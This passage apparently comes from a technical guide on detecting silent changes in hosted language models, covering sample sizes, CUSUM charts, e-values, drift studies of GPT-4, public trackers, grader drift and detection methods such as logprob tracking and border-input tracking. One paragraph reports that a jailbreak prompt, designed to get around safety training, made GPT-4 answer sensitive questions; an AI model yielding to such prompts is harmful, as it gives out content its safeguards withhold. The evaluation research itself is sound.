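So far the examples have assumed that a change reaches every request. It may instead reach one region, one group of servers or only long prompts. If a share s of requests is affected and the score on those requests falls by d, the average over all requests falls by

s × d + (1 − s) × 0 = s × d

The sample-size formula has the square of the fall in its denominator, so the number of questions grows roughly as 1/s². Here a fault lowers the score on affected requests from 80% to 50%, and the tester compares two independent runs:

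| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average score | Questions needed per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 points | about 36 |
| 10% | 3 points | about 2,900 |
| 5% | 1.5 points | about 11,500 |
| 1% | 0.3 points | about 281,000 |

A benchmark with a few hundred questions would probably miss the fault, even though the service would seem obviously broken to customers who hit it. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a constant factor, but doesn't change how that number grows as the change to be detected gets smaller.

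A tester who can guess which requests are affected is much more likely to detect the change. If only long prompts are affected, she can test only long prompts, and the first row of the table applies again. But if the provider assigns each account to one version, her requests may all be affected or all be unaffected. In that case, more questions from the same account won't help, but having a few colleagues run the test from their own accounts might.

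The same arithmetic applies when a change affects only some topics. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument*, further training on harmful advice lowered a model's score on self-interest by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change. Scoring each group separately avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent groups and a 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. *evalci* offers standard corrections, which require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *A Calibrated Instrument* instead used new questions for the two behaviours that had seemed to change most. On these questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out an effect because it looked large.

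### Testing every hour

Frequent testing brings a similar problem. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so an hourly test at the 5% level will raise about 438 false alarms a year on a service that never changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly, which at the 5% level would have produced about 227 false alarms a day.

A crude remedy is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the tester can divide 5% by 8,760, the number of hourly tests in a year. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.5, and each test then needs 3.7 times as many questions to keep its power. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule, flagging a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. This suited their survey because they could not check most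 alarms, but such a strict rule can miss smaller changes.

Strict thresholds also waste information, because they judge each hour alone. Ten slightly low scores in a row are suspicious even if none of them is remarkable. Factory engineers, who had the same difficulty in monitoring production lines, developed control charts, which track a measurement over time against preset limits. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. To watch for a fall from a baseline μ, the tester updates a running total after each score xₜ:

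Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ) − k)

The evaluator raises an alarm when the running sum S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, usually half the drop the evaluator wants to detect, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in S. The floor of zero on S keeps a run of good scores from hiding a later decline.

Suppose the baseline is 80%, hourly scores have a standard error of 2 points, and a tester sets k to 1 and h to 10 to catch a 2-point fall. After k is subtracted from each shortfall, scores of 77, 78, 76, 78, 76 and 77 add 2, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2. The total of 12 exceeds h and sets off the alarm, though no single score was more than two standard errors below the baseline. With these settings, standard theory gives an average delay of about 10 hours after a 2-point fall and one false alarm in roughly 930 hours. A chart that reacts only to single scores three standard errors below the baseline has a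 similar false alarm rate but takes about 44 hours on average to catch the same fall.

CUSUM needs a well-measured baseline and errors that are independent from one hour to the next. Errors from hosted models may not be independent, since the models' unintentional variation depends on traffic, which follows the time of day. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days would remove some of that daily pattern. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative worth exploring for their own method.

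### Evidence that a tester can check at any time

An ordinary p-value is valid when the tester fixes the number of answers in advance. If she checks the p-value after every batch of answers and stops the first time it falls below 5%, her false alarm rate is much higher than 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends e-values, which stay valid under such optional stopping.

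An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a fair one-dollar bet that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the tester can't expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence that it has. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value, so the tester can stake her winnings from one bet on the next.

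The alarm rule comes from Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the tester raises the alarm when the product reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long she monitors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule for checking a model's work step by step while it is still producing an answer.

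Testers can convert p-values into e-values. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.04 into 2.5 and one of 0.01 into 5. Three rounds with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 have e-values whose product is about 31, which triggers the alarm. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, so a round with little sign of change reduces the product.

Leshin and colleagues built their monitor on e-values. In each round, the monitor sends 800 short requests and compares the answers with a baseline set. In trials on a model they ran themselves, it flagged a new model family, a new version and two other kinds of change in the first round after the change. It needed 18 rounds, or about 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. One round gave too little evidence of so small a change, so the monitor had to accumulate evidence over many rounds.

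Multiplying e-values preserves the guarantee only if each round is a fair bet given the earlier ones. Comparing every round with the same baseline breaks this condition, because an unusual baseline makes all later rounds look unusual too. A tester can avoid this by collecting a large baseline at the start and using a fresh portion of it for each round.

Long quiet periods also delay detection. With the conversion above, 24 uneventful rounds typically shrink the running product to about 0.01, so after a change on the second day it must grow about 2,000-fold to set off the alarm. E-detectors, a version designed for changes that begin at an unknown moment, start a new bet in every round and add up the winnings. With the alarm set at 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 rounds, or about six weeks of hourly tests. A tester who wants no more than one false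 alarm a year on average would set it at 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

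## Comparing benchmark scores from different dates

Many hosted models already have published benchmark scores, so a tester can often compare two dates without having planned to. Several research teams have done this and found that hosted services do change, but also that a quirk of the test can look like a change in the model.

### Services that return labels

In *How Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) re-tested commercial machine-learning services from the years before chatbots. Each service took a photograph, a recording or a piece of text and returned a label, such as the emotion on a face. They sent each of 12 datasets to three services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, and report significant shifts in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. The preprint, *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), counts any change in accuracy of more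 than one percentage point, so "significant" refers to size, not to a statistical test. Most of the shifts were between 1 and 3 points, but Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20.

The direction of a shift often depended on the data. Amazon's service for judging whether a review is positive or negative improved on three datasets and got worse on the fourth. To see what lay behind such shifts, Chen and colleagues compared confusion matrices. Each cell of the matrix gives the share of items that have true label i and receive label j:

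Cᵢⱼ = Pr(true label = i, returned label = j)

Subtracting the old confusion matrix from the new one shows which mistakes have become more common. Suppose accuracy on reviews rises by 2 points. The share of reviews wrongly labeled positive may have fallen by 3 points while the share wrongly labeled negative rose by 1 point, which is worse for a customer who mainly wants to find praise. When IBM's speech service lost 7 points of accuracy on another set of spoken digits, one major cause was that it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five".

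Estimating a whole matrix takes many paid requests, so the researchers designed a method that sends more requests for the kinds of data where the service's answers vary most. If a service labels every picture of a dog correctly but guesses on cats, a few dog pictures are enough, and the rest of the requests should use cat pictures. In the best allocation, each group's share of the requests is proportional to p × σ, where p is the group's share of the dataset and σ measures how unpredictable the service's labels are within it. The method needed up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling to reach the same precision.

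In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 63 combinations and to 2022, and found shifts in more than 60% of them. Accuracy understated how much had changed. For example, about 10% of Amazon's labels for film reviews were different, but its accuracy moved by only about 1 point. On spoken digits, Microsoft's average confidence score rose by about 32% in a year while its accuracy fell slightly. A customer who sends every item below 90% confidence to a human would have seen the staff's workload change.

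### The prime-number test

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to think step by step and then say whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the GPT-4 result as proof that the model had become much worse.

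Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always "prime". They ran the models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", whatever the number.

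In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of its answers:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 500 primes | 488 | 12 |
| Correct on 500 composites | about 352 | 499 |
| Score on primes alone | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Score on all 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

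The figure of 352 comes from subtraction and is correct only if the answers for the primes were the same in both versions of the paper. A program that always answered "composite" would score 0% on the original test and 50% on the revised one, and the June version behaved much like this.

The March version got about 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right, which seems better than guessing. The apparent conflict with the critics' result may come from how the two teams chose their composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to identify them as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that checks the last digit and otherwise answers "prime" would score about 67% on the first set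 and 0% on the second.

The same pair of models therefore shows a fall of 95 points, a fall of 33 points or hardly any difference in ability, depending on which numbers the tester picked, and the arithmetic is correct in each case.

The two teams also disagree about whether the March version actually checked divisors when it wrote out its steps. For the number 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to try and then wrote that none of them worked. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this as evidence that the model only pretended to check. Chen and colleagues print the same answer as an example of correct reasoning, and add that on a second attempt the model went through the divisors one by one. Asking for steps did help the March version, which scored only 59.6% without them. The June version gave a one-word answer even when asked for steps, so it scored about 51% either way.

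### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models get most of their capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for the same model. Developers regularly repeat fine-tuning, which is cheaper and can change behaviour a great deal. A lower score after an update may therefore mean that the model no longer does something it still can do.

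In the study's programming test, Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, to GPT-4 and asked for "the code only". They sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks before and after its code, which made the file invalid. The judge did test whether code was correct, contrary to what the critics wrote, but it couldn't run those tests on a file that the marks had broken.

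In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. The March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%, so the June version apparently wrote better code. They still count the formatting as a fault because the prompt had asked for code alone. A developer whose program passed the answers straight to another program would also consider it a fault, though someone copying code from a chat window would probably never notice it.

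Formatting can also make an update look better than it is. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% when it was run through LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. In at least one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer but gave it in a format LangChain could not read. Some of the apparent gain in knowledge therefore came from better compatibility with one library's prompt.

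The distinction between ability and behavior matters even more for refusals. Out of 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 and then 8. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4's response rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. That drop doesn't mean GPT-4 had lost the ability to answer, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI added stronger safety measures. On opinion polls, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1% because it had started replying that it had no personal opinions.

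GPT-3.5 kept answering the polls, but its June version gave a different opinion from its March version on 27% of the questions. Chance can't explain most of the difference, since two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

A tester who wants to know whether a model's behaviour has changed should repeat the old prompt exactly. If the score has dropped, finding out whether the model still has the capability requires trying other prompts and a more forgiving way of reading the answers. If either restores the score, the capability is still there. If neither does, it may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. In the toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, a detailed instruction was the best of four prompts for general comments until the last model update, after which a short instruction with two examples beat it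 by 8.7 points. A developer who re-tested only the old prompt would have overestimated how much of the performance loss was unavoidable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a change in a model's behavior can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. Someone who has spent weeks finding prompts that work has to find new ones, even though the model still has the capability.

### An update with a version number

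"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared two versions that OpenAI had named separately, although it is often cited as proof of silent changes. OpenAI offered both through its API as snapshots, which are model versions that have a fixed name, usually dated, and that the provider says it will keep the same. Anyone could run the two on the same day. The study measures how much one update changed the model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI ever changes a model without saying so. OpenAI had denied deliberately degrading its models, and Matei Zaharia, one of the study's authors, confirmed that the team wasn't alleging that it had.

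Customers who used an alias, a name that the provider may point at a newer version, got the new behaviour under the old name. Ma and colleagues note that "gpt-3.5-turbo" first meant the March snapshot and later the June one. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but told a reporter that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

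### Repeating a test on one fixed version

Comparing a snapshot with itself at different times is closer to a test for silent changes. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o1-preview twice on a set of competition problems, six weeks apart. OpenAI had documented no change to either model in between. GPT-4o's scores on a problem about rockets and satellites differed significantly between the two dates. No other problem showed an effect that strong, and the study included a separate significance test for each combination of problem and prompt, so this one result is modest evidence of a change.

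Tschisgale and Wulff followed up an earlier study with far more data in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). From August to October 2025, they asked a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 the same multiple-choice question about batteries and bulbs ten times every three hours. They collected 6,930 answers, each scored from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63, with no lasting trend. This was probably enough data to detect a difference of about 0.02 between the first and second halves of the period, so the snapshot's performance on this one question seems to have stayed the same for three months.

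Tschisgale and Wulff also report daily and weekly cycles. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths and shows how much of the variation each accounts for. Six cycles passed their significance test and together accounted for 20.3% of the variation. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that lower the quality of answers.

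The paper's own numbers make this doubtful. The analysis covered 88 possible cycles and tested each at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance if there were no rhythm at all. The total variation is also no larger than random sampling would produce. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten should have a variance of about

0.26² / 10 = 0.0068

even if the service never changed. The six cycles have a combined power of 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total, the total is about 0.0069, which leaves very little for a real rhythm to explain.

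Their advice to spread measurements evenly over at least a full week is still sensible, because it protects a comparison against any cycles that do exist. They also cite a radiology study that found measurable changes in hosted models' performance from one month to the next.

### Trackers that re-run a benchmark every day

Since 2025, several projects have re-run the same tests on a schedule and published the results. Leshin and colleagues mention Jacob Phillips's DailyBench and MarginLab's tracker for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. They point out that such evaluations are usually expensive, which limits how many models and providers a project can cover.

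MarginLab's tracker runs 50 tasks a day from the public set of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming work. That set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tracker's developers estimated that this would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API, so they used a $200-a-month subscription instead. A score of 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so one day's result is little help in spotting a small decline. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that MarginLab also combines the results by week and by month, which gives a steadier reading. A very bad fault may show up within a day, but a decline of a few points would take weeks to confirm.

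The tracker's setup also changes over time. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the most advanced model. This is the right choice for telling users whether today's product is worse than last week's, but it's less useful for detecting changes in the model. Claude Code is a program wrapped around the model, and a fault in that program can lower the tracker's score even when the model is the same. Anthropic introduced one such fault in late January 2026 and removed it two days later.

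Another tracker, AI Stupid Level, avoids comparing scores from different versions of its test. According to its *AI drift detection*, each detector needs ten days of daily medians on the current test version before it can raise an alarm. The detectors use the Page-Hinkley test, which is closely related to the CUSUM chart, and respond only to a sustained fall in scores. On 8 November 2026 the project was running 75 detectors on 25 models, and none had raised an alarm. This is some evidence against large, lasting declines on those tests, but the detectors don't detect improvements, brief faults or changes that don't affect the score.

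Some trackers are much smaller. ModelRegression runs 30 programming and reasoning tests a day on each model, so a single flipped result moves the score by more than 3 points. LLM Weather sends seven fixed prompts every four hours. Its *About & Methodology* says it will report "that something changed, not why", but also says that a small fixed set makes drift "unambiguous". Fixed prompts rule out a change in the questions, but with only seven of them, chance can still move the score a long way.

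### What a repeat has to hold fixed

A published score depends on much more than the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) warns that choices made at every stage of running a benchmark can affect the result. Its list, as summarised in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, covers both the test setup and how the tester reaches the model. The setup includes the prompts, the scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps), the environment in which its code runs, and the scoring. Access includes the choice of API and provider. Epoch AI says scaffolds and providers have an especially large effect.

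Anyone who repeats an old evaluation needs to keep all of these the same, or at least know which ones have changed:

| Condition | How it can change unnoticed | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A software library rewrites its template | The full text sent, with any worked examples |
| System prompt | The tester relies on a default, and the provider edits it | The exact text, or a note that there was none |
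| Settings | A default temperature, reasoning level or length limit changes | Every value, including those left at the default |
| Route to the model | A gateway passes requests to a different provider | The provider and endpoint for each request |
| Tools and scaffold | The program updates itself | The version number, and a copy if possible |
| Web content | Pages change, or someone posts the answers online | Copies of the pages that the model retrieved |
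| Test software | An outside judge adds tests or updates a programming language | The whole environment, in a form that still runs |
| Questions and answer key | The benchmark's maintainers correct mistakes | The exact release, with a list of the questions used |
| Grader | The grading model or its instructions change | The grader's version and prompt, and the raw answers |

Some parts of a test are outside the tester's control. The LeetCode judge in the ChatGPT study belongs to another company, which can revise its tests at any time. The study's LangChain test had the models search Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Benchmarks also change because of bug fixes and new data, as *Understanding AI Benchmarks* notes, so an old score may come from a version of the test that no longer exists.

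A tester can check for many of these problems by repeating the test on a control, an open model whose weights she keeps on her own computer. If the control scores the same as before, the questions, software and scoring are probably still sound. If its score has fallen too, she should look for a fault in the test before blaming the provider. The control can't reveal a change in the route to the hosted model, because it doesn't use that route.

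Good records help when a control isn't available. Epoch AI says its database keeps the prompt, answer and score for each question, and internally links every evaluation to the exact revision of the code that produced it. With records like these, a tester can find out which of the conditions in the table differ, even years later.

### When the grader is a hosted model too

Many evaluations ask for essays, advice or drawings, which a simple script can't mark, so testers often use another language model, usually a hosted one, to grade them. In July 2026 Dylan Castillo tested whether AI developers had trained their models to draw pelicans riding bicycles, a well-known informal benchmark. Seven models each drew 48 combinations of animal and vehicle three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Willison (2026) describes how two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, helped to evaluate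 them. Anyone who repeats the test next year will be relying on all nine hosted models to stay the same, including the two that helped with the evaluation.

A little algebra shows how a grader can create a false change. Suppose that a share q of the answers is right, and that the grader passes a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The reported score is

score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

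Suppose 85% of a service's answers are right. In April, the grader passes 96% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, so the reported score is 84%. By October, the grader's provider has made it a little stricter, and it passes 92% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. The score falls to 80%, although 85% of the service's answers are still right.

The error can also hide a real decline. If only 81% of the answers are right in October, but a more lenient grader now passes 98% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones, the score is still 84%. Asking more questions wouldn't help in either case, because the same altered grader would mark the extra answers.

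Regrading the stored April answers separates the two effects. For the team that scored 84% in April and 79% in October, the results might look like this:

| | April's grader | October's grader |
|---|---|---|
| April's answers | 84% | 80% |
| October's answers | no longer possible | 79% |

In this example, 4 of the 5 points come from the grader and only 1 from the service. The fourth cell would be a useful check, but the team can fill it only if April's grader is still available. The grader should mark both sets of answers on the same day, in mixed order and without dates, so that any change in the grader partway through affects both sets equally.

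Even an unchanged grader distorts the result somewhat. If a and b are constant, the reported change is (a − b) times the real one, so with April's grader a real fall of 5 points shows up as a fall of 4. The problem is more serious when the service's style changes, because a and b may then differ between the old answers and the new ones. A grader biased toward long answers will give higher scores when a model merely becomes wordier. Regrading the April answers doesn't fix this, because the grader still treats the two styles differently.

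To measure that bias, the team can have people grade a sample of answers from each date and calculate a and b separately for each sample. It can also avoid grader drift by using an open model and saving its weights, though a weaker grader may make more mistakes. Simple scripts don't drift either, but they can be just as sensitive to style. In the LeetCode case, the judge applied the same rule to both versions of GPT-4, and formatting marks alone turned a gain of 18 points into a loss of 42.

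## Experiments on models changed on purpose

When a hosted model's scores differ between two dates, outsiders can rarely confirm that the service changed. Researchers therefore test detection methods on an open model and a copy that they have altered by a known amount. Because they know which model was altered, they can count each method's misses and false alarms.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark for such experiments, called TinyChange. It turns one model into 58 altered copies, with alterations that grow in powers of two:

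| Alteration | What it does | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training, adjusting all the weights | 1 step | 512 steps |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trains a small addition to some of the weights | 1 step | 512 steps |
| Pruning | Removes a share of the weights, either the smallest or a random selection | 1 in 1,024 | All |
| Noise | Adds a random number to every weight | Standard deviation 2⁻¹⁵ | Standard deviation 1 |

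Each fine-tuning step uses one conversation between a real user and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues wanted realistic alterations that would be hard to detect, so they chose conversations that resemble what the models already produce. In their first study, they made 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They compared each copy with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times.

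A detection method reduces each comparison to one number, which should be larger when the model has changed. The ROC AUC is the probability that a comparison with an altered copy gets a larger number than a comparison of the original with itself. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. An average AUC over many alterations doesn't show whether the method fails on some of them. A method that always detects four-fifths of the alterations and is no better than chance on the rest averages 0.9 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), the same as a method that scores 0.9 on every alteration.

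### Comparing whole answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the full text of old and new answers. They send 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collect about ten answers to each at temperature 1, stopping each answer after 50 tokens. They then do the same with a second model, or with the same service on a later date.

To measure how far apart the two sets are, they use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If y and y′ are old answers to a prompt, z and z′ are new ones, and k is the kernel, the distance is

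D = mean k(y, y′) + mean k(z, z′) − 2 × mean k(y, z)

Suppose the old answers are "Paris is lovely" and "Paris is large", the new ones are "Paris was lovely" and "Paris was large", and each word is one token. The two old answers match in two positions, and so do the two new ones. The four pairs of an old answer and a new one match in 1.5 positions on average, so D is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the model hadn't changed, an old answer would resemble the new ones as much as it resembles other old ones, and D would be close to 0. The tester averages D over the prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test.

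With enough answers, a kernel that counts only identical answers would detect any difference, but a small sample of 50-token answers may not contain two that are identical. Counting matches by position works with far fewer answers but misses some changes. For example, a model might switch from answering "red car" or "blue van" equally often to answering "red van" or "blue car" equally often. Each position still has the same mix of words, so the true distance is 0 and more answers won't help.

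Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantised or watermarked. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. A watermark biases the model's choice of words so that the provider can recognise the text later. The test had a median power of 77.4% against these changes, but its power was much lower for the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits to 16.

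They also trained a model further on programming examples and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after 42 training steps. Training on programming had changed the model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts, which suggests that a tester can detect many changes without guessing what the provider was trying to improve.

### Tracking the first token's log probabilities

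Logprob tracking needs only a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer. Chauvin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request, ten times in the experiments, and do the same on the second date.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
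4. Average each token's logprob over the old replies and over the new ones.
5. Average the absolute differences between the old and new figures.
6. Run a permutation test on the result.

With n tokens, old averages āᵢ and new averages b̄ᵢ, the statistic in step 5 is

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If the logit for "yes" again falls from 2 to 1.8 in the earlier model that chose between "yes", "no" and "maybe", the logprobs move from −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 to −0.48, −1.28 and −2.28, so S is about 0.11. If random splits of the pooled replies seldom give an S above 0.02, the change is obvious.

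Longer prompts hardly improve detection. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, beat the shortest by about one percentage point of AUC. Chauvin and colleagues had expected a result like this because fine-tuning and quantisation usually affect all of a model's weights, and so can change its response to any prompt.

One experiment compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and an ordinary benchmark re-run. The benchmark consisted of 100 algebra questions, each asked ten times, from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Accuracy was compared question by question, so gains on some couldn't cancel losses on others.

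| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

The benchmark performed nearly as well as logprob tracking, and with only five models the intervals overlap widely. Re-running an old evaluation can therefore detect altered weights quite well if the tester repeats the questions and compares the answers question by question. The main drawback is that it cost over 2,000 times more than logprob tracking. The low score for model equality testing doesn't contradict the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues found, because TinyChange includes much smaller alterations than the ones they tested.

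The methods differ more clearly in the smallest change they can reliably detect. To reach an AUC of 0.9, model equality testing needed half of the weights to be missing, the algebra questions needed one in 16, and logprob tracking needed at most one in 1,024, the smallest share in the benchmark.

LoRA was hard for every method. For the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues explain this with linear algebra. A change to a table of weights breaks down into independent patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and its overall size is the square root of the sum of their squares. LoRA can reproduce only a fixed number k of these patterns, so at best its size is

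√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

In TinyChange, k is 8, while an ordinary update can contain many more patterns. The experiment also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and left all other weights unchanged.

Logprob tracking can't detect a change in the service's temperature setting, because logprobs always refer to temperature 1. It would also miss the change if a provider shortened answers at busy times by making the end-of-answer token more likely, because the first token could stay the same.

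### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, some of the same researchers get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first output token.

On an ordinary prompt, one token is clearly the most likely and remains so after a small change to the model, so the answer at temperature 0 doesn't change. On a border input, two tokens are tied for most likely, and the answer alternates between them. Even the slightest change to the model breaks the tie, and the answer settles on one token.

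The effect depends on temperature. If one token's logit is higher than the other's by δ, and no other token is in contention, the sampling formula gives that token a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

Suppose an update shifts δ by just 0.01. The table shows the leading token's probability before and after, first for a tie and then for a token that had been ahead by 1:

| Temperature | Tie | Clear leader |
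|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 72.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes this with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). With only two tokens and a small shift δ, the paper's formula reduces to

SNR² = δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens. For a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. For a clear leader, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio falls to 0. The number of answers a tester needs is proportional to 1/SNR². On a tie, cutting the temperature to a tenth therefore cuts that number to about a hundredth, as long as the shift is small compared with the temperature.

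Exact ties between logits should be extremely rare, because logits can take any value. In practice, computers round them, which makes ties more common. Logits also vary slightly between requests. This variation is a nuisance in an ordinary re-run at temperature 0, but here it lets the tester find near-ties by looking for answers that keep switching.

The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researchers tried 20,000 candidates per model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. They then sent each of five border inputs 50 times to build a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 one-token requests in total.

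The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any token appears on one date but not on the other. Three answers to one prompt are too few for this rule, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will give three identical answers a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With ten answers, that falls to 0.2%. The researchers instead measured how much the mix of answers had changed between the dates and averaged the result over the five prompts. With two tokens, this measure is the difference in one token's share.

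Here is an example with invented counts, where each pair gives the number of answers with token A and with token B:

| Prompt | Reference | Later, unchanged model | Distance | Later, changed model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27, 23 | 2, 1 | 0.13 | 3, 0 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 25, 25 | 1, 2 | 0.17 | 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30, 20 | 3, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 22, 28 | 1, 2 | 0.11 | 0, 3 | 0.44 |
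| 5 | 26, 24 | 2, 1 | 0.15 | 3, 0 | 0.48 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.50 |

The unchanged model gave token A three times on prompt 3 by chance, which by itself would look like a broken tie. But the chance of an unchanged model giving three identical answers on all five prompts is about (¼)⁵, or one in a thousand, so 15 requests are enough to distinguish the changed model. In the experiments, five prompts sampled ten times each also worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

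The researchers tested B3IT on altered copies of nine models with up to 9 billion weights. It reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year. At the same cost, the best competing text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. That method's highest AUC was 0.88, at $67 a year. B3IT reached 0.87 even when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the first study. The $2.2 pays for a complete test every hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking pays for one request an hour. A complete test of ten logprob requests every hour would cost about $1.40. The AUCs of 0.9 and 0.915 also come from different models and different ranges of changes.

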